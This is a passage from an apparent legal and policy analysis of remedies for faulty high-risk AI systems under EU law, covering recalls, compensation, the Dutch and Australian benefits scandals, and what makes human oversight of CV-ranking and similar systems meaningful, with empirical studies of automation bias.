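Enforcement has weak points too. Mintz's evidence that Everalbum deleted its models is the company's own compliance report. The legal basis is also uncertain, because the FTC has obtained model deletion orders mainly through settlements, and the remedy has hardly featured in litigation, according to the law review site Jotwell. In 2021 the Supreme Court limited the FTC's power to make companies give up money they had gained unlawfully. The legal scholar Wilf-Townsend argues that deleting a model is a different kind of remedy, so that ruling may not apply to it.

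In the EU, an authority may already be able to order deletion. Article 16 of the general market surveillance regulation lists destroying a product or making it inoperable as possible corrective actions. The authority would have to show that a milder measure was not enough.

### When use should stop until the repair is checked

Repairing a system while people keep using it is reasonable if the fault is unlikely to do serious harm in the meantime and the provider understands what caused it. If the CV-ranking system's instructions give an outdated accuracy figure that is nearly right, the vendor can correct it without interrupting anyone's work. The vendor can also fix missing logs this way if nothing else suggests the rankings are wrong.

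If the fault could seriously harm people, they should stop using the affected part of the system until someone other than the provider has tested the repair. This applies to a CV-ranking system that marks down women. An applicant may lose a job each time the system rejects her, she is unlikely to discover the reason, and a later update will not reverse the decision. The retailer could still use the software to collect applications and arrange interviews, just as Waymo still uses its cars in the city.

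The main objection to outside checks is that they cause delay, especially when authorities have few staff, and NHTSA's long Autopilot inquiry makes this a serious concern. But hiring software is easier to check than a car, because a tester can run the old and new versions on the same past applications without affecting any applicant. The tester can then compare error rates for women, older applicants and other groups, including those the vendor did not examine. This should take days or weeks once the data are ready.

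A repair to human oversight needs a different test. If the vendor adds a warning to help recruiters question doubtful rankings, the tester would have to give recruiters lists with known errors and compare how many they catch with and without the warning. Running the software on old CVs will not show whether recruiters pay attention to the warning. The Autopilot recall also suggests checking whether the new feature is on by default and how easily users can turn it off.

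The AI Act does not generally require an outside check before a repaired system returns to use. Even when a new conformity assessment is needed, the vendor of a CV-ranking system carries it out itself. The 15-working-day limit for complying with an order under Article 79 adds to the pressure for a quick patch. However, Article 16 of the general regulation lets an authority set conditions that a product must meet before the provider can supply it again, and these could include passing an independent test.

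Authorities should be especially ready to do this when a fault returns after a repair, because the provider may not have found the real cause and has already failed once to catch the problem in its own tests.

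## What people harmed by a faulty system can claim

Repairing or recalling the CV-ranking system protects future applicants but doesn't help those it has already screened out, and the jobs they applied for have gone to others. Remedying that harm means reconsidering the old decisions or paying compensation. The AI Act requires neither, so most claims depend on other laws.

### Whether anyone must reopen past decisions

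The Act contains no general duty to reopen decisions made with a faulty system, but other laws can fill part of the gap. National administrative law often allows or requires public bodies to correct unlawful decisions. Article 2(11) of the Act, in Osborne Clarke's text, allows member states and collective agreements to give workers more protection than the Act does. A union could therefore negotiate a rule requiring the employer to review every promotion decision it made with a system that later proves faulty. Such a rule might not help rejected job applicants, who have never worked for the retailer.

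The retailer can reopen old applications fairly easily if it acts soon, by running the corrected system on them and seeing who would now reach the shortlist. But it only has to keep the system's logs for six months, and data protection law discourages it from storing applications for long. If someone discovers the bias two years later, the retailer may no longer know whom it rejected.

### Complaints and explanations under the AI Act

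Article 85 lets any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act complain to the market surveillance authority. The complainant need not be a victim, so a trade union could complain about the ranking system on behalf of applicants who know nothing about it. The authority must take complaints into account in its surveillance work, but the article sets no deadline and does not entitle the complainant to compensation or to a decision on her own case. Data protection law is stricter, because a complainant can go to court if the data protection authority does not update her on her complaint within three months.

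An Article 85 complaint is therefore mainly a tip. Company insiders may have better evidence than applicants, and Article 87 extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report breaches of the Act.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation from the deployer. It applies when the deployer bases a decision on output from an Annex III system, the decision significantly affects someone, and that person believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. A rejected applicant who suspects discrimination should qualify. The retailer must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision.

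The right has several limits:

- It does not cover Annex I products, such as surgical robots, or systems used in critical infrastructure.
- EU or national law can make exceptions to it.
- It applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right.
- It probably does not cover older systems that stay outside the Act because their design has not changed.
- Article 99 sets no maximum fine for breaching it, so penalties depend on national law.

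It is also unclear how much the system must have influenced the decision. Recital 171, reproduced in Hannes Snellman's *Post-market monitoring, information sharing, market surveillance*, refers to decisions "based mainly upon the output", while the article omits "mainly". A retailer could rely on the recital to argue that its recruiter made up her own mind, but the article should prevail.

Even a good explanation has limited use. The retailer might tell an applicant that the system ranked her 64th because of a three-year career break, and that the recruiter interviewed the top ten. She could ask whether the system penalises women who have taken time off to raise children. But an explanation of one applicant's ranking cannot show that women did worse as a group, and Article 86 does not oblige the retailer to change its decision.

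### Rights under data protection law

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives stronger rights to people subject to decisions based solely on automated processing. These may include some decisions that a human nominally approves. The people affected can obtain meaningful information about the logic involved. Where the GDPR allows such a decision because of a contract or their consent, they can also ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

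The EU's highest court explained the right to information in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment found her credit standing insufficient. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the company responsible for an automated decision must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how. The company cannot meet this duty just by handing over the algorithm. One suitable way is to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

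The Court also limited companies' use of trade secrets as a reason to withhold information. A company that considers the information a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. National law cannot exclude access automatically whenever a trade secret is at stake.

The explanation is meant to let people contest the decision, according to paragraph 55 of the judgment, as summarised by datenrecht.ch. In a hiring case, the retailer might have to tell an applicant that she would have reached the shortlist with one more year of experience. If she has that extra year and the system misread her CV, she can point to the error, though contesting the decision is less useful once someone else has the job.

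Getting this information can also take years. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to give it to the customer, but more than five years later the Court of Justice was still clarifying what the company had to tell her.

### Compensation for defective products

People harmed by a defective product can claim compensation from its manufacturer without proving carelessness. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), the new Product Liability Directive, extends this rule to software, including AI systems. EU member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December, while older products stay under the 1985 directive.

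The claimant must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. With AI, the manufacturer holds most of the evidence, so the directive allows the court to order it to disclose relevant evidence, with safeguards for trade secrets, if the claimant presents enough facts to make her claim plausible. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form.

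Secondly, the court must presume that the product is defective if:

- the manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breaches a mandatory safety requirement intended to prevent that kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during normal use.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. If the case is so complex that the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, she need only show that whichever she cannot prove is likely. The directive's recitals, published by the Council of the EU, list machine learning as a possible source of such difficulty and do not require her to explain how the AI system works. The manufacturer can rebut all these presumptions.

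The second presumption connects the directive to the AI Act because, according to the recitals, it covers products that lack legally required logging. Once the Act's requirements apply, a patient injured by a surgical robot without proper logs could use their absence to establish a defect. A recall helps her less, because the court can take it into account but it does not create a presumption. A manufacturer therefore does not concede the case by recalling its product promptly.

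Poor human oversight does not excuse the manufacturer. If a defective surgical robot makes a wrong movement and the surgeon fails to stop it, the manufacturer is still fully liable to the patient, because someone else's mistake does not reduce its liability. The manufacturer also cannot rely on having warned the surgeon to stay alert, since warnings do not make a defective product safe and lapses in concentration can count as foreseeable use.

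The directive's main weakness is that it covers only death and personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. Under its recitals, purely financial loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves create liability.

| Harm | Covered by the new directive? | Another possible basis for a claim |
|---|---|---|
| A surgical robot injures a patient | Yes | National medical liability law |
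| An AI tool deletes someone's family photos | Yes, unless she can restore them at no cost | Contract law |
| A biased ranking costs an applicant a job | No | Discrimination law |
| A faulty credit score costs someone a loan | No | Data protection law or national liability law |

The directive therefore helps least with the systems in Annex III, which mostly make or influence decisions about people. A rejected applicant could try to claim if the rejection led to a medically recognised psychological illness, which counts as personal injury. She would have to show that the software was unsafe, not just unfair, and few such claims are likely to succeed.

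Claimants have three years to sue from when they knew, or should have known, of the damage, the defect and who is liable. The right to compensation normally expires ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if an injury is slow to appear.

Many countries were late in adopting the rules. Less than four months before the deadline, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to a count by the law firm Reed Smith (*EU Product Liability Directive*, 2026). Twelve states had drafts, seven had taken first steps and five had made no known progress. In Germany, the new rules cover apps and AI from 9 December (Nicolas, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, 2026). Five days before the deadline, Austria had no government bill before parliament (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). In a country that is late, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive directly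 against a private company. She may have to use the old national rules or sue the state for its delay.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In September 2022, the Commission proposed a second directive, the AI Liability Directive, to help people whose claims fall outside product liability. It would have left national law to decide who was liable for what, but made claims based on fault easier to prove. Courts could have ordered the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presumed a causal link, according to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a summary of the proposal's history.

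Causation is hard to prove, as the ranking example shows. Of the 180 qualified women the system wrongly left out in the vendor's test, 60 would have reached the shortlist if its error rate had been the same for women as for men. Without further evidence, each of the 180 has a one-in-three chance of being one of those 60. A court that requires causation to be more likely than not would therefore reject every claim, even though the bias harmed about 60 women.

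The proposal probably would not have solved this. Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025) gives discrimination in recruitment as an example of a claim the proposal would have simplified. But one of its recitals excluded damage caused by a human assessment when the AI system only advised the person deciding. A retailer whose recruiter reviews each list could have invoked that exclusion. Cristina Frattone, in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), criticises the exclusion because people may follow a system's advice without properly checking it, though she thinks courts could have read it narrowly.

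In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. The formal notice appeared on 6 October 2025 (EAPIL, *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability*, 2025). *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October 2026. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives the EU a full rulebook. However, the Act gives victims no right to compensation, so this reply leaves that issue unanswered.

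### Discrimination law and collective actions

The rejected applicant's most promising claim is under discrimination law. Under EU law, if she establishes facts that suggest sex discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. The vendor's test results could provide such facts, if she can get them.

Her claim is normally against the retailer, which may then try to recover any compensation it pays from the vendor under their contract. Compensation can be small. In Germany, an applicant who would not have got the job even without discrimination can receive at most three months' salary for non-financial harm. Few people will risk a lawsuit for that, especially if they only suspect that software treated them unfairly.

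Under data protection law, anyone who suffers financial or other harm from a breach of the GDPR can also seek compensation from the organisation responsible. They have to show actual harm as well as the breach.

Collective actions spread the cost of suing over many people. Under the EU's directive on representative actions, approved organisations can sue on behalf of consumers, including for breaches of the AI Act. This could help borrowers whom a bank has wrongly scored. Job applicants probably do not count as consumers, so they would depend on national forms of group action, which vary widely.

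### What redress took in the Netherlands and Australia

Two scandals show how much work remains after an authority stops using a faulty system. In both, governments wrongly demanded money from people on benefits, but only the Dutch case involved machine learning.

The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, often making them repay tens of thousands of euros. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores, without learning why the model had flagged them. The model was only part of the cause. Officials used it to help choose whom to investigate, but they decided on the repayments themselves, under rules that could cost parents a whole year's benefit for a small mistake. Other families came under suspicion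 through ordinary fraud investigations.

In December 2020, a parliamentary inquiry condemned the parents' treatment, and the government promised each victim at least €30,000. The government resigned the following month. About 70,000 parents applied for redress, and the authorities recognised some 40,000 as victims, which brings the minimum payments alone to €1.2 billion. Many had lost far more than the benefit, including homes and jobs, so officials had to assess their losses individually and were still doing so in 2025.

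Australia's scheme, known as Robodebt, ran from 2015 to 2019 and used simple arithmetic, not machine learning. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including those when she had no job. The system treated the difference between this average and the income she had reported as undeclared income and raised a debt, which she had to disprove. Software that only follows rules written by people generally falls outside the AI Act, so a similar scheme in the EU might not count as an AI system.

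The government stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before a court declared one of the debts unlawful. The government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. From 2020 it refunded roughly A$750 million to about 381,000 of them and cancelled the remaining debts. In June 2021 a judge approved a further A$112 million from a class action, an average of less than A$300 per person. In September 2025, after a public inquiry had exposed more of what officials knew, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation.

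Australia's government could issue refunds relatively quickly because it had a record of every payment it had taken. Compensating people for the consequences took much longer, both there and in the Netherlands. Rejected job applicants have no payment to get back, so their claims would resemble the slower Dutch cases. Someone would have to work out which applicants would have been hired and what each had lost.

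## What meaningful human oversight is

Compensation comes late, if at all. A rejected applicant would be better off if someone caught the error before she lost the job, and the AI Act gives that task to the overseer. Article 14 requires high-risk systems to be designed so that the overseer can do this "effectively", but does not define the word.

### What the provider and the deployer must do

Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, particularly those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. The vendor should therefore improve its data to remove a bias where it can, rather than leave recruiters to catch it.

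The oversight measures must suit the system's risks, its autonomy and the context of use. The provider can build them into the system, for example as a button that rejects a ranking. It can also specify measures for the deployer to carry out, such as a rule that recruiters read a sample of low-ranked applications. Article 14 accepts either kind or both. Whichever it chooses, the provider must supply the system in a way that enables the overseer to do five things:

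- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected results;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output more than its reliability warrants;
- interpret the output correctly, for example by knowing whether a score of 80 means a strong candidate or just a better one than most of the others;
- decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
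- intervene in its operation or bring it to a safe halt, for example with a stop button.

The provider has to enable these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". A stop button matters more on a surgical robot than on a CV-ranking system. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) criticises the list as a loose collection that puts a concrete item like the stop button beside a vague duty to enable understanding. The list mentions automation bias but not fatigue or lack of motivation, and it covers the system's output but not its input. A recruiter who understands the scores could still miss that the software had read only the first page of a scanned CV.

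Article 14 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition that picks people out of a crowd. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. If a stadium's system flagged a visitor as a banned fan, one steward's check would not be enough. The rule does not apply to systems used for law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The exception can therefore remove the second check in fields where a wrong match can do the most harm, by leading to an arrest or a refused entry.

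Article 26(2) requires the deployer to assign oversight to suitable people and support them. Sterz and colleagues point out that the Commission's original proposal mentioned this only in a non-binding recital. Because the duty is now binding, the retailer breaches its own obligation if a store manager forbids recruiters to reject rankings, however good the vendor's design.

### Oversight and the human in the loop

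A human in the loop takes part in each decision, whether or not she has real influence on it, though many people use the term interchangeably with "oversight". In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish the two by what happens if the person does nothing. If the process cannot finish without her, she is a "gate", and they call her a human in the loop. An example is a recruiter who must approve interview invitations before the software sends them. If the process carries on without her but she can stop it or change the result, she is a "switch". The recruiter would be a switch if the software sent the invitations unless she objected within an hour.

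The same recruiter can be a gate for some applicants and at most a switch for others. She is a gate for the people she invites, because nobody gets an interview until she picks them. But if she opens only the top ten applications, the applicant ranked 64th receives a rejection without her doing anything.

Baum and Laux argue that oversight in the legal sense is always a switch, because the overseer supervises a process from outside. A recruiter who clicks "approve" on every list without reading it is in the loop but oversees nothing. That warning is sound, but the general claim does not fully fit the Act. The two-person rule is a gate, since the deployer may not act on a match until both people confirm it. Article 14 also expressly covers systems that make recommendations to human decision-makers, many of whom will also be the overseers.

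Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but warn that she may be too involved in the process to question it. They suggest a separate overseer who looks at patterns across many decisions, or software that shows the recruiter where her judgement differs from an independent benchmark.

### Decisions based solely on automated processing

EU data protection law has its own rule on human involvement. Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) treats this as a prohibition in principle, so a company can breach it even if nobody complains. Such decisions are lawful only if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law that contains safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent.

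In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), known as SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved, the CJEU considered who makes the decision. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency gave her her score and outlined its method, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its customers made the actual decisions.

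The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if lenders drew "strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan when the score was low. On a narrower reading, the woman could not have got an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not have owed her one because it had made no decision, and the bank could not have given one because it generally did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

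The same reasoning could apply to hiring. If the retailer almost always rejects applicants with low scores, the score may count as the decision even though a recruiter signs the rejection letters. But the ruling concerned three separate parties, and the Court was trying to close a gap between two of them. The Court also relied on the German court's description of how banks behave, as Verfassungsblog (2023) notes. It did not specify how much independent human judgement would take a decision outside Article 22.

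### Token review

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal came closer to that question in April 2023. Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, and the drivers wanted to know what data the decisions were based on. Uber replied that its software only signalled possible fraud and that a risk team in Cracow then investigated each case by hand. WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the case, records that nobody had contacted the drivers personally or heard their side. The court found that Uber had not shown that the review was much more than "a purely symbolic act". It therefore rejected the company's attempt to rely on a human in the loop, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

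In 2021 a lower court had reached the opposite conclusion about Uber's review. The drivers had not contested the company's description of it, and Dutch civil procedure treats an uncontested statement as proven, as EU Law Analysis (2021) explains. The result therefore depended heavily on whether Uber had to produce evidence. After the drivers won, the court found in October 2023 that Uber had failed to comply with the ruling and ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties, Eurofound reports.

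The Dutch data protection authority has also fined Uber nearly €825 million in a case that partly concerned account deactivations. CNIL's *Automated decisions* reports that the authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" in some deactivations. Such an absence is easier to establish than token review, where a person looks at the case and the dispute is over what that person contributes to the decision.

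Baum and Laux contrast the two laws by their wording: Article 22 asks whether a human was present, while Article 14 asks whether she was effective. The Uber ruling narrows that contrast, because the court looked past the reviewers' presence to what they did. The laws still differ in other ways:

| | GDPR, Article 22 | AI Act, Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Every high-risk AI system, even if a person makes the final decision |
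| What it requires | A legal ground for the decision, and safeguards for the person affected | A design that allows effective oversight |
| If a person genuinely decides | It no longer applies | It still applies |

The GDPR gives a company a reason to add a human reviewer, because her involvement can free it from the prohibition on solely automated decisions. If courts accepted a purely nominal reviewer, applicants would be worse off than with no reviewer, since they would lose the safeguards and gain no real check.

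Under the European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines, adding a human reviewer does not take a system out of the AI Act's high-risk class. As the law firm Arthur Cox summarises the reasoning, a person's involvement cannot change the system's intended purpose or the area in which people use it.

### Two accounts of effectiveness

Sterz and colleagues start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They then ask what a person needs in order to do that reliably, and arrive at four conditions:

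- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a suitable response.
- Self-control: she can decide on a course of action and follow it through, which she may be unable to do if she is exhausted or the work is too dull to hold her attention.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other interests.

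On this account, an overseer is effective if and only if she meets all four conditions to a sufficient degree. The first three together make her morally responsible for the outcome, so the account summarizes effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

Most of Article 14's list fits the scheme. Being able to override and stop the system gives the overseer causal power, and being able to understand and interpret it gives her epistemic access. The Act has little direct equivalent for fitting intentions. But a recruiter whose manager judges her only on finding the best candidates quickly may have little wish to look for unfair rejections. Sterz and colleagues describe this conflict in hiring, where the person who must correct unfairness may also have to invite only the applicants who seem strongest.

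Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, instead judge the effectiveness of oversight by how much less likely or less severe it makes harm from the system. They distinguish three ways to reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence, as when it cannot read a CV and passes it to the recruiter. Error detection requires the recruiter to notice that a result is wrong even though the system appears to be working. Synergy requires her to correct wrong results and leave right ones alone, well enough that she and the system together do better than either would alone.

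The vendor's test from earlier illustrates the difference. The system wrongly left 180 of 1,000 qualified women off the shortlist. Suppose recruiters review the lists, notice 75 of these errors and put 60 of the women back. They also remove 20 qualified women whom the system had included. The number wrongly left out falls from 180 to 140, so on this measure oversight has reduced harm. But if the same recruiters would have left out only 130 women without the software, there is no synergy, and the retailer would have treated these applicants better by not using the system.

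The reduction in harm is hard to measure because it depends on what would have happened without the overseer, and a retailer rarely learns which rejected applicants were qualified. Serious harms may also be too rare to count. The four conditions are easier to check in advance, since an authority can ask whether the recruiter has training, time and permission to override. But they contain words like "sufficient", which Sterz and colleagues leave open on purpose because different systems need different levels of knowledge and power. A recruiter could therefore seem to meet every condition and still make the shortlist worse.

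The two are best used together. Reduced harm is the test of whether oversight is meaningful, and the four conditions help explain why oversight fails and what to change. Article 14 requires a system that people *can* effectively oversee and makes reducing risk the *aim* of oversight, but it does not expressly require proof that harm has fallen.

### Three hard cases

A recruiter who approves all 200 lists in a year because all of them are sound can still be exercising meaningful oversight. Baum and Laux point out that careful monitoring without intervention provides a safeguard if she would have stopped a bad result. A colleague who approves 200 lists without reading them provides no safeguard but leaves an identical record. Their records would differ only if they were given a faulty list, whether by chance or as a test. An approval rate of 100% is therefore a reason to investigate, but not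 proof of failure.

Suppose a recruiter sees that the system is ranking qualified women too low but is not allowed to change the list. Sterz and colleagues would call her a mere observer. They would say the same if she had an override button but the retailer always ignored it, because the button would be only a "pseudo-option". In both cases she provides no meaningful oversight of the decisions, and she may be blamed for errors she could not prevent.

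Her reports could still lead the vendor to retrain the system. Gaube and colleagues count flagging a case and passing it to a colleague as forms of intervention. The retailer and vendor together therefore have some oversight of future decisions, but only if someone acts on her reports.

The hardest case is an analyst who monitors totals and never looks at individual applications. She still oversees the system, because she can see a gap between women and men that the recruiter would miss in a single vacancy. Gaube and colleagues call this systemic oversight, and distinguish it from real-time oversight of individual results and from compliance oversight, which enforces legal and contractual duties.

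A hiring example from Gaube and colleagues shows why a company may need more than one kind of overseer. A system scores recorded job interviews from 0 to 100% by transcribing the applicant's answers and evaluating the text. Poor sound leads to transcription errors, especially for people whose first language is not English, and these errors can lower their scores. The hiring manager receives a warning about sound quality and can assess the affected applicant herself. A technician watches for shifts in the scores of whole groups and can switch the evaluation off. Compliance officers judge whether the problems others report concern fairness. When Gaube and colleagues wrote down who was responsible for what, they found a risk in dividing the work this way, because each overseer may assume that another is dealing with a problem.

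The analyst's oversight is therefore meaningful against group bias, provided she can have the system changed or stopped. It does little for an applicant whose CV the system misread, because the rejection has usually gone out by the time she sees a problem in the totals. The exception is when the retailer holds all rejections until she has checked them as a batch. Article 14 also refers to overriding the output "in any particular situation", so a retailer that relied on the analyst alone would probably not meet its requirements.

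### The argument for relying on oversight

The argument that human oversight gives people real control over high-risk systems has four premises:

1. Overseers can detect the system's errors.
2. They are able and willing to act on what they detect.
3. Their actions improve results on balance.
4. Outsiders, such as authorities and courts, can verify all this.

Oversight has to get through the first three in sequence. In the shortlist example, recruiters missed 105 of the 180 errors, so nothing they did afterwards could help those women. They noticed another 15 errors but did not correct them. They then removed 20 women who should have stayed, which undid part of the benefit. A retailer could improve any one of these figures and still gain little if another got worse.

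The fourth premise is different because oversight could work well even if nobody outside the retailer could tell. But an authority would then have no basis for relying on it as a safeguard, and no way to order a correction when it failed. In the two Uber judgments, for example, the courts disagreed about whether Uber's review was real, largely because only one of them required evidence.

The premises can hold for one system and fail for another. An overseer may easily notice that a warehouse robot has stopped, but have no way to tell that a credit score is 30 points too low. The Act requires oversight for both kinds of system, so the argument must also hold for the difficult cases.

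### Whether people are owed oversight anyway

A rival view holds that people deserve human oversight even if it does not reduce errors. In *Better together?*, Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) identify two reasons for this view in the literature, alongside the hope that humans will correct bias. The first is accountability. Software cannot bear moral or legal responsibility, so a person should answer for what it does. The second is empathy. They give the example of a teacher who talks to a failing student, learns that the student is caring for siblings, and extends a deadline where a rigid rule would have imposed a penalty. Many writers also link oversight to human autonomy, and a job applicant may feel it is beneath her dignity for a machine alone to decide whether she is hired.

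This view is persuasive in hiring, where an applicant has an interest in being heard and in being able to ask someone for reasons, even if the ranking was right. The view also explains why the Uber drivers, whom nobody had heard, were treated wrongly, even without proof that any of them was innocent of fraud.

It is weaker as a reading of Article 14. Corrêa and colleagues note that the Act gives preventing risk as the aim of oversight and does not mention autonomy. The article does cover risks to fundamental rights, and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects human dignity, so dignity has some relevance. But if dignity is relevant because it is a right at risk, the question is still whether oversight reduces that risk.

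The accountability argument is also weaker than it first appears, because although software cannot be sued, the vendor and the retailer can, and they are better able to pay than a recruiter. On Sterz and colleagues' account of moral responsibility, the recruiter can answer for a decision only if she understood it, was able to change it and was in control of her own actions. A recruiter who merely approves lists does not make the process accountable, and she does not show an applicant empathy if she never reads the application.

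The rival view therefore does not depend on the third premise, that intervention improves results on balance, but it still depends on much of the first two. Its defenders must also justify any harm that oversight causes. If human review led to more wrongful rejections, people would lose jobs for the sake of a benefit that the retailer could provide with less harm, for example by letting rejected applicants put their case to someone with the power to reconsider it. The GDPR already requires something similar for automated decisions that rest on a contract or consent. Where oversight leaves the number of errors unchanged, dignity and accountability may be reason enough to keep it, but they do not justify claiming that the retailer's recruiters make the system safe.

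## Whether overseers notice errors and improve results

Human oversight improves the CV-ranking system's results only if recruiters correct more errors than they add by overriding correct recommendations.

### When intervention helps

Suppose the system recommends either an interview or a rejection for each applicant, and the recruiter can reverse any recommendation. The result depends on three numbers:

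- *e*, the share of recommendations that are wrong;
- *c*, the share of those errors that the recruiter catches and corrects;
- *f*, the share of correct recommendations that she wrongly overrides.

The final error rate is:

*e*(1 − *c*) + *f*(1 − *e*)

The part before the plus sign is the errors she leaves in place, and the part after it is the errors she adds.

Suppose the system errs 10% of the time, and the recruiter catches 30% of its errors but overrides 5% of its correct recommendations. Out of 1,000 applicants, the system gets 100 wrong. She corrects 30 of these and leaves 70, but also overrides 45 of the 900 correct recommendations. That makes 115 errors, so the error rate rises from 10% to 11.5%. To break even, she would have to catch 45% of the system's errors.

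If the system errs in only 2% of 1,000 cases and the overseer still overrides 5% of its correct recommendations, her review adds more errors than it removes. Even if she catches all 20 of the system's errors, she adds 49 new ones.

Repairing a system can therefore make useful oversight harmful. If the system erred 20% of the time, the same recruiter would reduce the error rate to 18%. If the vendor then halved the system's error rate to 10%, she would make the results worse.

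The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but they rarely are. Interviewing an unqualified applicant wastes an hour, while rejecting a qualified one may deprive her of a job. In the 10% example, the recruiter corrects 30 errors and adds 45, so oversight is still worthwhile if a corrected error would have done more than 1.5 times as much harm as an added one. In the 2% example, the ratio would have to exceed about 2.5 even if the recruiter caught every error. The retailer can influence this ratio by letting recruiters add people to the shortlist but not remove them. If there are enough interview slots, a mistaken override then leads only to an extra interview.

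The formula also assumes there is a right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that oversight under Article 14 covers unfair outputs as well as inaccurate ones, and asks whether the overseer must adopt the provider's idea of fairness. If the vendor and the retailer disagree about what is fair, they will also disagree about which overrides are mistakes. Most of the experiments below avoid this problem by using cases whose answers the researchers already know.

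### Biased advice in hiring and lending

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's research service, tested whether professionals correct a discriminatory system. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 HR and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. From each of 12 pairs of applicants, the professionals chose one to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and decided how much of a small loan to repay. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had done well.

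About a third of the professionals decided without AI. Another third received advice from a "generic" AI, which took gender and nationality into account and favoured men and Germans. The rest received advice from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told participants which kind they had. The screen showed how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade, so participants could see that the generic AI gave men better grades for being men.

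Participants were no less likely to follow the discriminatory AI than the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women. With the fair AI this preference disappeared, and with the generic AI they discriminated against women and Italians. The fair AI did not reduce bias by nationality.

Yet even when the AI clearly preferred one applicant, participants chose that person only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that the problem was algorithm aversion, a tendency to reject automated advice, and not automation bias. But the generic AI still shifted decisions against women. Participants rejected much of its advice without singling out the discriminatory part, so a high override rate is poor evidence that overseers are catching errors.

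The generic AI predicted applicants' performance somewhat better than the fair one, so the design gave participants a financial reason to follow it. Real recruiters may face a similar conflict if their employer rewards them for good hires.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, found that people followed biased advice much more closely. They asked 528 people in the United States to pick three of five male candidates to interview, with four minutes to read the CVs. Two candidates were white, two belonged to one other racial group, and the fifth was clearly unqualified. Each participant first chose without AI and then, for other jobs, with simulated AI recommendations.

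For high-status jobs, the results were:

| AI recommendations | How often participants picked more white than non-white candidates |
|---|---|
| None | 49% |
| Balanced | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 75% |
| Only white candidates | 90% |
| Only non-white candidates | 9% |

The researchers based the moderate bias on the behaviour of real language models. In that condition the AI favoured white candidates about 74% of the time, and participants reproduced its bias almost exactly. Even people who rated the recommendations as poor changed their choices in some conditions.

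The four qualified candidates were about equally good by design, so participants lost nothing by following the AI, and no single choice was wrong. Most participants also had little or no hiring experience. Both factors probably made them more compliant than professional recruiters would be. However, real recruiters also have difficulty noticing a bias that appears only across many vacancies.

In the University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025), lead author Kyra Wilson said that people accepted the AI's biases "unless bias is obvious". Each participant saw the most biased recommendations only once, so they had little chance to notice a pattern.

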